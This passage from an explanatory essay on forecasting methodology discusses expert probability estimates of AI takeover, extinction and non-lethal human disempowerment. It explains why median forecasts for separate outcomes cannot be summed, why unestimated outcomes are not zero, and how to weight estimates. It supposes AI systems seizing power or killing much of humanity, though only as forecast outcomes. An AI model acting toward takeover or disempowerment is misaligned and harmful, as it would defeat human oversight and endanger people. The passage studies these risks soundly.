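Greenblatt thought extinction and collapse made up a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from takeover. Multiplying the concerned group's 20 per cent by four would give 80 per cent, but there's no reason to think the group shared his ratio. Its median forecast was a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which suggests its members expected far more deaths than he did.

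Medians for separate outcomes can't be reliably added or subtracted. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that any of six bad outcomes would happen by 2100. The concerned group's median was 35 per cent, although its medians for the six separate outcomes add up to only 23.5. The sceptics' six medians add up to 7.6 per cent, almost exactly their overall median, but that was luck. To isolate non-lethal disempowerment, researchers should ask each person to divide 100 per cent among mutually exclusive outcomes and then publish the averages, which do add up.

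**Entering zero for something nobody estimated** is the easiest mistake to make in a spreadsheet, where the sum treats an empty cell as zero. A study that covers only deaths gives no evidence that non-lethal disempowerment is impossible. If a forecaster has estimated only the lethal cases in the worked budget, the total is "at least 6 per cent", and the remaining row should be marked as not estimated.

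If a decision requires a single number, even a rough guess is better than zero. Someone who puts 90 per cent weight on the sceptic's estimate of 0.03 per cent and 10 per cent on the first forecaster's 3.2 per cent should enter about 0.35 per cent. That is more than ten times the sceptic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the weight on the forecaster's estimate.
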